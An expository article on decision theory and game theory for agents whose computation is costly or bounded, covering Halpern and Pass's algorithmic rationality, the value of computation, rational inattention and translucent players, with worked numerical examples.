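# Decision theory with costly or bounded computation, and games between translucent players

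## What standard theory assumes about thinking and about other players

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. Game theory studies choices whose results also depend on what other agents choose. An agent can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program, as long as it has options and prefers some results to others. Economists and mathematicians gave both theories much of their modern form in the 1940s and 1950s, and philosophers and computer scientists now use them too.

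Standard decision theory assumes that an agent finds its best option without spending any time, memory or effort on the search. Standard game theory assumes that a player who considers changing her plan expects everyone else to keep to theirs. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, computer scientists at Cornell University, have worked on theories without these idealisations. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), players choose computer programs, and running a program reduces their payoff. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2018), players believe that others might notice a change of plan and respond to it. Both works build on the standard vocabulary, which this section explains first.

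### Choosing under uncertainty

An *act* is something the agent can do. A *state* is a way the world might be, for all the agent knows. Act and state together fix an outcome, and the *utility* of an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it. The *probability* of a state is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the agent takes it to be, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. The *expected utility* of an act *a* is then the average of its utilities, weighted by probability:

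EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) · u(*a*, *s*), summed over all states *s*.

Standard theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a gamble that wins €20 or loses €10 with equal chances. If a fair coin decides the outcome, the states are heads and tails, and the acts are to bet or to decline. If utility is money in euros, betting has an expected utility of ½ × 20 + ½ × (−10) = 5 and declining has 0, so the agent should bet. With a bent coin that makes the bet lose two times in three, the expected utility of betting falls to 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer either act.

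Utility need not be proportional to money. Suppose someone owns only €10, and her utility is the square root of the euros she ends up with. Betting on the fair coin gives her an expected utility of ½ × √30 + ½ × √0, about 2.74, while declining gives √10, about 3.16. She should decline, even though the bet would make her richer on average.

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic justification for maximising expected utility. They proved that an agent who meets three conditions ranks gambles as though she had computed their expected utilities. First, she can rank any two gambles, and her rankings never run in a circle. Second, if she ranks three gambles as good, middling and bad, some mixture of the good and the bad one is as attractive to her as the middling one. Third, if she ranks one gamble at least as high as another, mixing a further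 gamble into both in the same proportion does not reverse the ranking.

The words "as though" matter because the theorem constrains what an agent chooses, not how she reaches that choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists after Paul Samuelson deliberately left the reasoning out and kept only the choices. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon thought this omission was what was wrong with the theory.

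### Strategies and equilibrium

The agents in a game are *players*. A player may start with some private information, which game theorists call her *type*. A *strategy* specifies what she does for each type she might have. In a game with a single move and no private information, a strategy is a move or a lottery over moves.

A strategy is a *best response* if no other strategy would give the player a higher expected utility, given what she believes the others are playing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. A strategy is *dominated* if some other strategy gives the player higher utility against every choice the others could make.

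The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version Halpern and Pass use, two firms each decide whether to cooperate or to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward *r*, and a firm that is sued loses a larger amount *p*. With *r* = 1 and *p* = 3, the payoffs are as follows, with firm 1's listed first.

| | Firm 2 cooperates | Firm 2 sues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 cooperates** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
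| **Firm 1 sues** | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If firm 2 cooperates, firm 1 gets 1 by suing and 0 by cooperating. If firm 2 sues, firm 1 gets −2 by suing and −3 by cooperating. Suing (usually called "defecting") is better by 1 in both cases, so cooperating is a dominated strategy. Firm 1 therefore doesn't need to predict what firm 2 will do. If firm 2 cooperates with probability *q*, firm 1's expected utility is −3(1 − *q*) from cooperating and 1 − 3(1 − *q*) from suing, a difference of 1 for every *q*.

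Firm 2 is in the same position, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to sue. Each then gets −2, though each would have got 0 if both had cooperated. The result is uncomfortable because neither firm has miscalculated.

Other games have no equilibrium in which each player settles on a single move. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat any fixed choice, and the only Nash equilibrium has both players picking each move with probability one third. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize their moves in this way.

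### The assumption that thinking is free

The sums in the coin bet take a few seconds, but the best choice under the theory would be the same if they took centuries. The theory assumes that the agent knows everything that follows, by logic or mathematics, from what it already believes. Philosophers call this assumption *logical omniscience*.

The assumption comes from the rules of probability. A mathematical truth holds in every possible state, so its probability must be 1, and the probability of a mathematical falsehood must be 0. An agent may therefore assign a 10% probability to rain tomorrow, but not to the billionth digit of π being a 7. Russell and Subramanian (1995) note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that even a perfectly rational agent calculates expectations from its own beliefs, so it can still be wrong about the world.

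Leonard Savage, a statistician who did much to found the theory of subjective probability, saw the difficulty. In a 1967 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints, he imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and suspected but could not prove that the attempt would end in paradox. Halpern and Pass open *Algorithmic Rationality* with a similar bet, on whether a long number is prime.

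In 1983 the statistician I. J. Good tried to repair the theory by suggesting that the agent imagine an accomplice who knows the digit but describes it only incompletely. The agent can then be coherently unsure about what the accomplice knows. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane kept the strict standard and proposed an index of how far an agent's probabilities fall short of it. These proposals make sense of being unsure about mathematics, but they do not by themselves determine when the digit is worth computing.

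Simon wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people perform the calculations of the standard theory in any choice of real complexity. Chess was one of his examples. Every position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play, and an agent with unlimited computing power would know which. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. He then tried a simpler procedure on two positions. The player looks for a line that leads to a clearly won position, checks the opponent's replies, and drops the line if a reply spoils it. This left fewer than 100 variations to examine in each position. A player who works this way stops when she finds a good move, without asking whether it is the best.

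His other example was the sale of a house. The seller sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and counts anything above it as satisfactory. One objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000. Simon answered, among other things, that offers may come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before she sees the next. He derived the best acceptance price for each day, which is what the seller can expect to get if she refuses that day's offer and behaves optimally from then on. Suppose each day brings one offer, $12,000 or $20,000 with equal probability, and on the third day she must take whatever comes. The third day's offer is worth $16,000 on average, so that is her acceptance price on the second day. Reaching the second day is worth $18,000, since she has an equal chance of getting $20,000 then or going on to a third day worth $16,000. Her acceptance price on the first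 day is therefore $18,000.

The arithmetic is easy, but it requires the probabilities of all future offers, which real sellers rarely have. Simon's seller starts with a high price, watches the offers that come in, and adjusts the price.

Simon considered subtracting the cost of search from the payoff and maximising the difference. He granted that if both were measurable in the same units, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence, but he held that the agent does not in general know these costs. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass assume instead that players know what every program costs to run. They defend this assumption for settings where players have enough experience with the programs or have analysed them well enough. Much of the disagreement between "satisfactory" and "optimal" accounts of limited agents is about whether the agent in a given case knows these costs.

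Good had taken the maximising side in 1971, when he distinguished two kinds of rationality. *Type I* rationality is the standard ideal, which ignores the time and effort of thinking, while *type II* rationality takes them into account. In Russell and Subramanian's formulation, an agent is type II rational if its deliberation and the act that follows together yield at least as much utility as any other pair of deliberation and act available to it. Suppose an hour of study would raise the expected value of a bet from 5 to 6, and the hour is worth 2 to the agent. A type I rational agent would make the better bet, but a type II rational agent would skip the study, since 5 is more than 6 − 2. This comparison is from an outside observer's point of view, however, and an agent that tried to make it itself would have to do more thinking.

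### Machines, limits and prices

To charge for thinking, or to ration it, a theory needs a precise notion of computation. Two are in common use.

A *Turing machine*, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions. At each step, the machine uses the symbol under the head and its current internal state to look up what to write, whether to move left or right, and which internal state to enter next. For any ordinary computer program, there is a Turing machine that does the same thing, so one can read "program" for "Turing machine" almost everywhere. The model also gives us a way to measure effort. Time is the number of steps, memory is the number of squares used, and program size is the length of the table.

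A *finite automaton* is a much weaker device. It has a fixed number of internal states and no tape. It reads its input one symbol at a time, and each symbol determines its next state. Its only memory is its current state. Two states are enough to check whether a string contains an even number of 1s. No finite automaton can check whether a string of arbitrary length contains as many 1s as 0s, because the difference between the two counts can exceed any fixed number of states.

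Automata are useful for games that the same players repeat many times. If the two firms meet every year, an automaton with two states, "cooperate" and "sue", can copy whatever the rival did the year before. An automaton that always sues needs only one state. One that cooperates for 99 years and sues in the hundredth needs about a hundred states, because it has to count the years.

Halpern and Pass trace two lines of research on such players. One began in 1985 with the game theorist Abraham Neyman, who limited the size of the players' automata. This is *bounded computation*, in which players can compute up to a fixed limit without penalty. Later work in this line sometimes limits time instead, and models players as Turing machines whose number of steps may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

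The other line of work, on *costly computation*, began in 1986 with the economist Ariel Rubinstein. His players may choose any finite automaton, but their utility depends on the moves it makes and falls as its number of states grows.

Limiting a player's computation creates different incentives from attaching a cost to it. Under a limit of ten states, a player cannot use an eleven-state automaton however much it would earn, and has no reason to prefer one state to ten if both earn the same. Under a cost of 0.05 per state, the player can use any automaton, but one with ten states has to earn 0.45 more than one with a single state to be worth using. Halpern and Pass use costs, with Turing machines in place of automata. The cost depends on both the machine and its input, because the same machine may run much longer on some inputs than on others.

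### The assumption that players are opaque

The other idealisation is easy to miss, because it sits inside the definition of a best response. Write σ for a player's strategy, σ′ for some alternative, and μ for her beliefs about what the others will play. Then σ is a best response if

u(σ, μ) ≥ u(σ′, μ) for every alternative σ′.

The same μ appears on both sides, so the player holds everyone else's behaviour constant when she imagines switching from σ to σ′. This is why the same *q* appeared in the sums for cooperating and for suing in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Halpern and Pass call players who reason like this *opaque*.

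Opaque players may know a great deal about each other. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do, and firm 1 can be certain that firm 2 will cooperate. But if firm 1 is opaque, it cannot believe that firm 2 would stop cooperating if firm 1 decided to sue. This assumption is natural when players choose simultaneously and in private, but less so when a board's decisions leak or a guilty expression reveals a person's intentions.

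Von Neumann and Morgenstern noticed this gap in the 1947 edition of their book. In a passage that Halpern and Pass quote, they observe that the rules make each player choose in ignorance of the other's choice, but that one player might still somehow have "found out" the other's strategy. They are not concerned with how she did so, though experience from earlier rounds would be one way.

The effect of a leaked move depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose move leaks in time for the opponent to react is certain to lose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a leak alone changes nothing, because suing is the better reply to either move. It can make cooperation worthwhile only if each firm also believes the other would answer cooperation with cooperation and a lawsuit with a lawsuit.

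## When another step of thinking is worth its cost

The *value of computation* is the expected utility of the act the agent will choose after computing, minus the expected utility of the act it would choose now, minus the cost of computing. Good's type II agent skipped an hour of study because the hour was worth 2 to it and would have raised the expected utility of its bet only from 5 to 6. The value of studying was therefore 6 − 5 − 2 = −1.

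The agent has to estimate this value before it knows the computation's result, so the first term is an average over the possible results. If no result would change the agent's act, the first two terms are equal and the computation is a pure loss.

### Guessing a hidden bit

Suppose a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A guesser gets 1 if she names it correctly and 0 if she doesn't. Before guessing, she may read signals. Each signal matches the bit with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and reading it reduces her payoff by 0.02. A signal stands for any step of thinking that gives a fallible indication of the answer, such as one run of a simulation. Halpern and Pass (2011) describe a guessing problem of this form in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, but they don't specify the numbers.

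With no signals, she is right with probability 0.5. Reading one signal raises this to 0.7, so its net value is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.18 and she should read it.

Now suppose she has to decide in advance how many signals to read, and then guesses with the majority. With three signals, the majority is right if all three are right (probability 0.343) or exactly two are (0.441), so she guesses correctly with probability 0.784. The same calculation for other numbers of signals gives this table.

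| Signals read | Chance of a correct guess | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.02 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.06 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.10 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.14 | 0.734 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.18 | 0.721 |

Five is the best fixed number of signals. Two more would raise her chance of being right by 0.037 but cost 0.04. An even number is never best, because a second, fourth or sixth signal can at most produce a tie, which leaves her no more likely to be right than before she read it.

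### When delay is the cost

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to the 1960s. In 1966, Ronald Howard worked out what outside information is worth to someone making a decision. Two years later J. E. Matheson applied the same reasoning to the results of the decision maker's own calculations, and Good independently suggested using it to control the search in a chess program.

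Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford University, developed a way for medical software to judge whether further computation is worthwhile. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) splits the value of a computation into two parts. The *object-related* value is what the computation adds to the decision about the patient. The *inference-related* value is the loss from the computing itself, such as the harm from waiting. Their net is the *comprehensive* value.

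Horvitz's example is a patient in intensive care with fast-changing respiratory symptoms. A program must estimate the probability of some condition before deciding on a costly treatment. It can use random simulation, which starts slowly but becomes precise, or a simplified model of the disease, which quickly gives a fair answer and then improves little. Horvitz drew the results as curves without numbers. The figures below are invented but follow the same pattern as his curves. Each minute of delay removes 10% of the decision's value if the patient is stable, and 50% if the patient is short of oxygen.

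| Minutes of computing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, ignoring delay | 40 | 70 | 85 | 90 |
| Simplified model, ignoring delay | 60 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| Simulation, stable patient | 36 | 57 | 62 | 59 |
| Simplified model, stable patient | 54 | 53 | 48 | 43 |
| Simulation, patient short of oxygen | 20 | 18 | 11 | 6 |
| Simplified model, patient short of oxygen | 30 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

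For the stable patient, the program should simulate for three minutes. A fourth minute would make the estimate more precise but the decision worse. For the patient who is short of oxygen, it should use the simplified model and act after one minute. Horvitz added that in an even greater emergency, a stored default rule could work better than both methods.

Simon had objected that an agent doesn't generally know how much it loses by thinking longer. Horvitz's answer was to have a physician estimate beforehand, when there is time, how much harm a delay would do. The program stores this estimate along with each method's usual rate of progress. This works for recurring emergencies in a field that experts know well, but it doesn't show that any agent can weigh its own thinking. Horvitz also saw that choosing between methods itself takes computation, and that some rough limit has to stop the regress.

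### Pricing single steps

Horvitz's program chose among whole methods. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the calculation to single steps, mainly in programs that play board games. Such a program makes an *object-level* decision about which move to play and a *metalevel* decision about what to think about next. *Learning to select computations* (2017) credits the standard definition of the value of computation to Russell and Wefald's *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). Under this definition, the value of a step is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent takes that step and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved.

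Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the working rule. The program repeatedly takes the step with the highest expected net value. When no step has a positive value, it plays the move that then looks best. Write α for the current estimate of the best move, and *p*(*x*) for the probability density of the new estimate *x* that some other move would have after further analysis. The expected benefit of the analysis is

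∫ *p*(*x*)(*x* − α) d*x*, taken over values of *x* above α.

Analyzing another move helps only if its new estimate is above α, the value of the best move so far, because a lower estimate would not change the program's choice. Suppose α is 10, and analysis would revise the other move's estimate to 5, 8 or 11 with equal probability. The expected benefit is ⅓ × (11 − 10), or about 0.33, so the analysis is worth doing at a cost of 0.2 but not at 0.5. If the highest possible estimate were 9, the analysis would have no benefit, and the program could skip it whatever the cost.

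Russell tested the rule on the board game Othello against standard alpha-beta search, which looks ahead a set number of moves and skips only lines of play that provably cannot matter. Against a version that looked six moves ahead, the program using the rule won six of eight games and examined about one-sixtieth as many positions (76,371 against 4,640,323). Eight games are weak evidence of which program is stronger, but the difference in positions is too large to be luck. The count leaves out the work of deciding which positions to examine, however, and Russell acknowledged that the benefit formula is hard to evaluate during play.

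### Why looking one step ahead fails

Russell and Wefald's definition assumes that the agent will continue in the best way after the current step. To apply it exactly, the agent would have to plan every later step too, which is usually harder than solving the original problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that Russell and Wefald had judged this intractable. Practical programs therefore estimate the value of each step as if it were the last.

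The shortcut fails in the hidden-bit problem. Suppose the first signal points to 1, so the guesser believes the bit is 1 with probability 0.7. A second signal would agree with the first with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, raising her confidence to 0.49/0.58, or about 0.845. It would disagree with probability 0.42, returning her confidence to 0.5. Her average chance of being right after two signals is therefore 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as after one.

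The second signal cannot improve her guess on its own, and this does not depend on the particular numbers. If it agrees with the first, she guesses 1, as she would have anyway. If it disagrees, the two guesses are equally good, so she can still guess 1. The second signal's net value is therefore −0.02, and a guesser who looks only one step ahead stops here, with a net of 0.68.

She would have done better to keep reading signals. A second and third signal together raise her chance of being right from 0.7 to 0.784 and cost 0.04, a net gain of 0.044. The second signal is worth reading only because it may create a tie that the third can break.

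### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

Hay and colleagues modeled the full problem as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model for sequences of decisions. The agent's situation is the list of its results so far. It can run another computation, which lowers its utility by *c* and adds a result to the list, or it can stop and take the act that now looks best. A *policy* specifies what to do in every situation, and its value is the expected utility of the final act minus *c* times the expected number of computations. Simon's house seller had the same kind of problem, with offers in place of results.

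In the hidden-bit problem, if the signals for 1 outnumber those for 0 by *d*, the odds in favour of 1 are (7/3)*ᵈ*, however many signals she has read. A sensible policy is therefore to read until one answer leads by a set number of signals.

The average number of signals such a policy uses is easiest to calculate for a lead of two. The guesser reads signals in pairs. The two signals in a pair agree with probability 0.58, and then she stops. Otherwise they cancel out and she starts again. She needs 1/0.58 pairs on average, or about 3.4 signals. The other rows below come from the same kind of reasoning.

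| Lead at which she stops | Chance of a correct guess | Average number of signals | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 1.0 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 3.4 | 0.776 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 6.4 | 0.799 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 9.3 | 0.780 |

The best policy is to wait for a lead of three. It earns 0.799, against 0.737 for the best fixed number of signals and 0.68 for looking one step ahead. It takes more signals on average than the fixed plan, but it takes them when they help. She stops after three signals that all agree, while someone with a fixed plan of five would take two more that could not change the guess.

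Hay and colleagues proved several results about when to stop. One is that, under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Knowing the bit for certain would raise the guesser's expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, so she should read at most 0.5/0.02 = 25 signals on average. The true average, 6.4, is well below this bound.

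The bound applies to the average, not to each case. Hay and colleagues showed, with an example very like the hidden bit, that it can be right to spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. The guesser who waits for a lead of three reads more than 25 signals about once in 250 times. By then she has spent over 0.5, more than certainty about the bit was ever worth to her. She is still right to go on, because she can't recover what she has spent, and if the signals are tied she is exactly where she was at the start, when another signal was worth reading. Halpern and Pass describe their guesser as ignoring everything after a certain number of signals. That is correct if she has to fix the number in advance, but there is no such number if she can decide as she goes.

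Other problems do limit how many steps are worth taking. Suppose the agent must choose between an option with a known chance of success *p* and one whose chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It can run trials of the unknown option at a cost of *c* each. Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy never runs more than *p*(1 − *p*)/*c* − 3 trials. With *p* = ½ and *c* = 0.02, that means at most nine. As trials accumulate, each one can shift the estimated chance of success by less, until no single result could shift it enough to justify the cost of a trial. The hidden bit has no such limit because a run of contrary signals can always cancel out the earlier ones.

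They also showed that the one-step shortcut can make an agent stop thinking too soon, as it does with the hidden bit. It never makes the agent think for too long, because whenever it calls for another computation, the best policy continues too. If the shortcut would stop now and in every situation that further computing could lead to, stopping is best. The ceiling of nine trials follows from this result.

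Hay and colleagues proposed a *blinkered* policy to avoid the one-step rule's short-sightedness without solving the whole problem. It plans any number of computations ahead but considers only computations about one option at a time. In simulated choices among 25 options, it did clearly better than the one-step rule. As the penalty for each computation fell, the one-step rule stopped improving because it soon reached situations where no single result could change the choice.

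### Why it is not a bandit problem

Many game-playing programs decide what to simulate next with methods designed for *bandit problems*, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates. The gambler learns something from each play, which may also pay out. A gambler who wants to earn well will therefore avoid machines that seem poor, even if there is more to learn about them.

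Simulations are different, as Hay and colleagues point out, because imagining a terrible move takes no more computation than imagining a good one. An agent therefore has no reason to avoid simulating a poor-looking option if a closer look might change its choice. Bandit methods also have no stopping rule, since the gambler just keeps playing, whereas a thinking agent has to act at some point.

In a large class of bandit problems, an agent can give each machine a score that depends only on that machine's own record, and playing the machine with the highest score is always best. Hay and colleagues showed by example that no such score exists for computations. In their example, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal chance, and option C has a known value. Finding out the value of A or of B costs 0.2.

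The value of thinking about one option depends on the other options. If C is worth 0, the agent should examine A first, which gives an expected net value of 1.05, compared with 1.01 if it starts with B. If C is worth 1 and A and B are unchanged, it should examine B first, which gives 1.20, compared with 1.14 if it starts with A. Learning about B is more useful in this case because the agent can fall back on C if B turns out badly.

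Hay and colleagues tested their approach in Go on a small 9 × 9 board. They modified an existing program, Pachi, to choose which immediate moves to simulate by the estimated value of each simulation, and kept the bandit method for positions deeper in the search. At 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the original. They tuned the stopping threshold on these same games, so the figure may be slightly too high. The advantage shrank with many more or many fewer simulations.

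### Charging for information instead of steps

The calculations so far assign a cost to each step the agent takes. Many economists instead base the cost on how much the agent learns, regardless of how it learns. This approach, called *rational inattention*, began with the economist Christopher Sims. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, H = −Σ P(*s*) log P(*s*), which is 0 for someone who is certain and highest for someone who thinks all states equally likely. With natural logarithms, a fair coin flip has an entropy of 0.693. The amount an agent learns is the average drop in entropy, called *mutual information*.

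In the version of Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, the agent can ask any question about the world, as precise or as vague as it likes. It chooses what to learn so as to maximise

expected payoff − λ × (entropy before − average entropy after),

where λ is the price of a unit of information. One interpretation is that the agent asks yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each, since the entropy charge is proportional to the expected number of questions it needs. Sims had also used a version with a fixed capacity, in which information is free up to a limit and unavailable beyond it. That is bounded computation, while a price λ resembles costly computation.

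Matějka and McKay proved that the agent will then choose at random in a particular pattern. If option *i* is in fact worth *vᵢ*, the agent picks it with probability

*wᵢ* e^(*vᵢ*/λ) / Σ *wⱼ* e^(*vⱼ*/λ), summed over all options *j*,

where *wᵢ* is how often it picks option *i* overall, before one knows which state holds. When the options look alike beforehand, the weights are equal and cancel out. What remains is the *logit* rule, which economists had long used to describe choices that contain errors.

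In the hidden-bit problem, a right guess is worth 1 and a wrong guess 0. With λ = 0.5, the guesser is right with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. Her entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.365 at an information cost of 0.164, so her expected payoff net of that cost is 0.717. If a right guess were worth 2 and information cost the same, she would acquire more information and be right 98% of the time.

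The weights matter when she starts with an opinion. If she begins 80% sure that the bit is 1, she guesses 1 about 89% of the time. She is right 98% of the time when the bit is 1, but only 47% of the time when it is 0. If she begins more than 88% sure that it is 1, she asks nothing and guesses 1.

This dependence on prior opinion removes an old objection to the logit rule. Under the ordinary rule, a traveller who is indifferent between a bus and a train takes each half the time. If there is a second bus, identical except for its colour, the rule predicts that she will take a bus two times in three. Matějka and McKay's traveller knows beforehand that the buses are equivalent, so she ignores one of them and her chance of taking the train stays at one half.

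The exponential form depends on the use of entropy. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) showed in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that other measures of information cost lead to other choice rules from a broad family. So people whose choices don't fit the logit rule may still be weighing information against its cost, but with a cost measure not based on entropy.

An entropy charge also differs from a fixed charge per signal because later signals add less information. The first signal about the hidden bit carries 0.119 bits of information, the second adds 0.100 and the third 0.086, and the total can never exceed one bit. A thousand signals cost 20 at 0.02 each, but less than 0.35 under the entropy charge with λ = 0.5.

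In *The Cost of Information* (2018), Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz argued that the two charges suit different activities. Sims's charge is for processing information, such as a reader's effort in taking in a newspaper, while theirs is for producing it, such as the newspaper's expense in finding things out. They required the cost of two independent pieces of evidence to equal the sum of their separate costs, so a survey of 100 customers costs ten times as much as a survey of 10. Together with a few other conditions, this rules out the entropy charge. They regard the choice between cost functions as an empirical question for each application. Simulation looks more like production, because the hundredth run takes a computer as long as the first.

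### What the data already imply

All information charges depend on how much uncertainty about the world the thinking removes, so they are zero for thinking that removes none. This is a serious limitation for a theory of thinking. For example, whether a given number is prime follows from the number itself, so a logically omniscient agent has no uncertainty about it, and the charge for finding out is zero.

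The entropy charge would still go wrong if we dropped logical omniscience and let the agent be unsure whether the number is prime. The answer is yes or no, so the charge is at most one bit, whatever the number. But a person can settle the matter for 91 in a few seconds by trying small divisors (it is 7 × 13), while a number with hundreds of digits is hopeless by hand. A charge per step would separate these cases because the larger number takes far more steps to test.

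Halpern and Pass give an example in which the standard value of information fails in the same way. A safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning it is worth $1,000,000. The combination is 40 binary digits long, and the agent has time to try about a million combinations (2²⁰). Knowing the first 20 digits is valuable because it shortens the search enough to make success certain. Without them, the agent has about one chance in a million of opening the safe, which is worth roughly a dollar. The standard calculation still values the digits at nothing, because they leave the secret equally likely to be any of the thousand numbers.

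Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, addressed the problem with a different measure of information. In the standard theory, processing data can never increase the information it contains about something else. Their measure counts only the information that an observer with given computing and modelling abilities can extract from the data, so computation can increase it. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but it is of little use to an observer who cannot factor it. The measure suits bounded computation well because the observer's abilities are fixed in advance. It doesn't determine whether an observer who could compute further should do so when that uses up resources.

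## Choosing a program instead of an act

The guesser's rule of reading signals until one answer leads by three is a simple program. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass let an agent choose among programs of any kind. The chosen program reads an input and computes an act. The agent's utility depends on the act and on the resources the program uses.

They call this a *computational decision problem*. It has eight parts:

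- *S*, the states of the world.
- *T*, the types. A type is the information the agent starts with, and it serves as the input to the program.
- *A*, the acts.
- Pr, which gives the probability of each pair of state and type.
- 𝓜, the programs the agent can choose from.
- C, the complexity function. C(*M*, *s*, *t*) is the time, memory or other resource that program *M* uses on input *t* in state *s*.
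- O, the output function. O(*M*, *s*, *t*) is the act that *M* produces on input *t* in state *s*.
- u, the utility of a state, a type, an act and a complexity taken together.

The expected utility of a program is then

EU(*M*) = Σ Pr(*s*, *t*) · u(*s*, *t*, O(*M*, *s*, *t*), C(*M*, *s*, *t*)), summed over all states *s* and types *t*.

This is the standard formula with a program in place of the act and a fourth argument in the utility function. If utility does not depend on that argument, a program is not penalized for using more computation, as in the standard formula.

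Utility is often the payoff minus a charge for each step, but it can depend on computation in other ways. In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, a right answer earns 10, and a program loses 10 only if it takes more than 2²⁰ steps (about a million). No slower program is worth running, so the penalty works as a hard limit, and the model for costly computation covers bounded computation as an extreme case.

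### The primality bet

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass describe a bet on whether a random odd number is prime or composite. The player wins 2 if she is right, loses 1,000 if she is wrong, and gets 1 if she passes.

Suppose the number is just above 2¹⁰⁰, so it has 31 digits. Near a large number *n*, about one number in ln *n* is prime. Here ln *n* is about 69, and leaving out the even numbers doubles the share, so about 2.9% of the candidates are prime. A program that always answers "composite" is right 97% of the time, but its expected utility is 0.971 × 2 − 0.029 × 1,000, or about −27, which is far worse than passing.

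A perfect test earns 2 minus its cost, so it beats passing only if it costs less than 1. Halpern and Pass set the cost at 2 for any program slower than one that prints a fixed answer, so the player should pass. Each percentage point of error lowers the expected payoff by about 10, so even a free test is worse than passing if it errs more than once in 1,002 tries on average.

Some programs fall between running a full test and running none. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) mention a "quick-and-dirty" program that passes if it finds no answer soon. One such program divides the number by 3, then 5, then 7 and so on. It answers "composite" as soon as a division leaves no remainder, and passes if none does. In the table, each division is assumed to cost 0.05 and a full test 2.

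| Program | Chance that it answers | Average cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "composite" | 1.00 | 0.00 | −27 |
| Always pass | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Divide by 3 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 1.28 |
| Divide by primes up to 7 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 1.43 |
| Divide by primes up to 19 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 1.47 |
| Full test | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Dividing by a prime *p* finds a factor in 1/*p* of the numbers still undecided, and each factor found raises utility from 1 for passing to 2 for answering. The expected gain is therefore 1/*p*, which is more than the 0.05 deducted for the division when *p* is 19 but not when it is 23. The program's total deduction varies with the input, from 0.05 for a multiple of 3 to 0.35 for a prime.

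### Before or after seeing the number

So far the player has chosen her program before seeing the number. If she could choose afterwards, one of two trivial programs would always earn 2, since one immediately prints "prime", the other immediately prints "composite", and one of them is right. No single program in the table averages more than 1.47.

In standard theory this timing makes no difference. A strategy that is best on average is also best for each type that can occur, because otherwise the player could improve it by changing what she does for that type alone. A program is harder to improve one type at a time. To give the right answer for each of about 6 × 10²⁹ odd numbers, it would have to store the answers, which takes a lot of memory, or work them out, which takes a lot of computation.

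Halpern and Pass hold that whether the program should be chosen before or after seeing the input depends on the application. A firm that buys software for cases it has not yet seen chooses before, while someone who already has the number in front of her chooses after. She still doesn't know which of the two trivial programs is right, so the model has to represent her ignorance.

### Impossible states

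Halpern and Pass model this with two states of nature. The number counts as prime in one state and composite in the other, and the probabilities of the states represent how confident the player is. If she gives "prime" a probability of 2.9%, answering "composite" is again worth −27, so she passes.

One of the two states is mathematically impossible. Philosophers call such states "impossible possible worlds", a phrase that goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka. The model also needs them for running times and outputs, because whether a given program halts on a given input within 2²⁰ steps is a mathematical fact. An agent that is two-thirds sure a program will meet this deadline assigns a total probability of ⅔ to the states in which it does.

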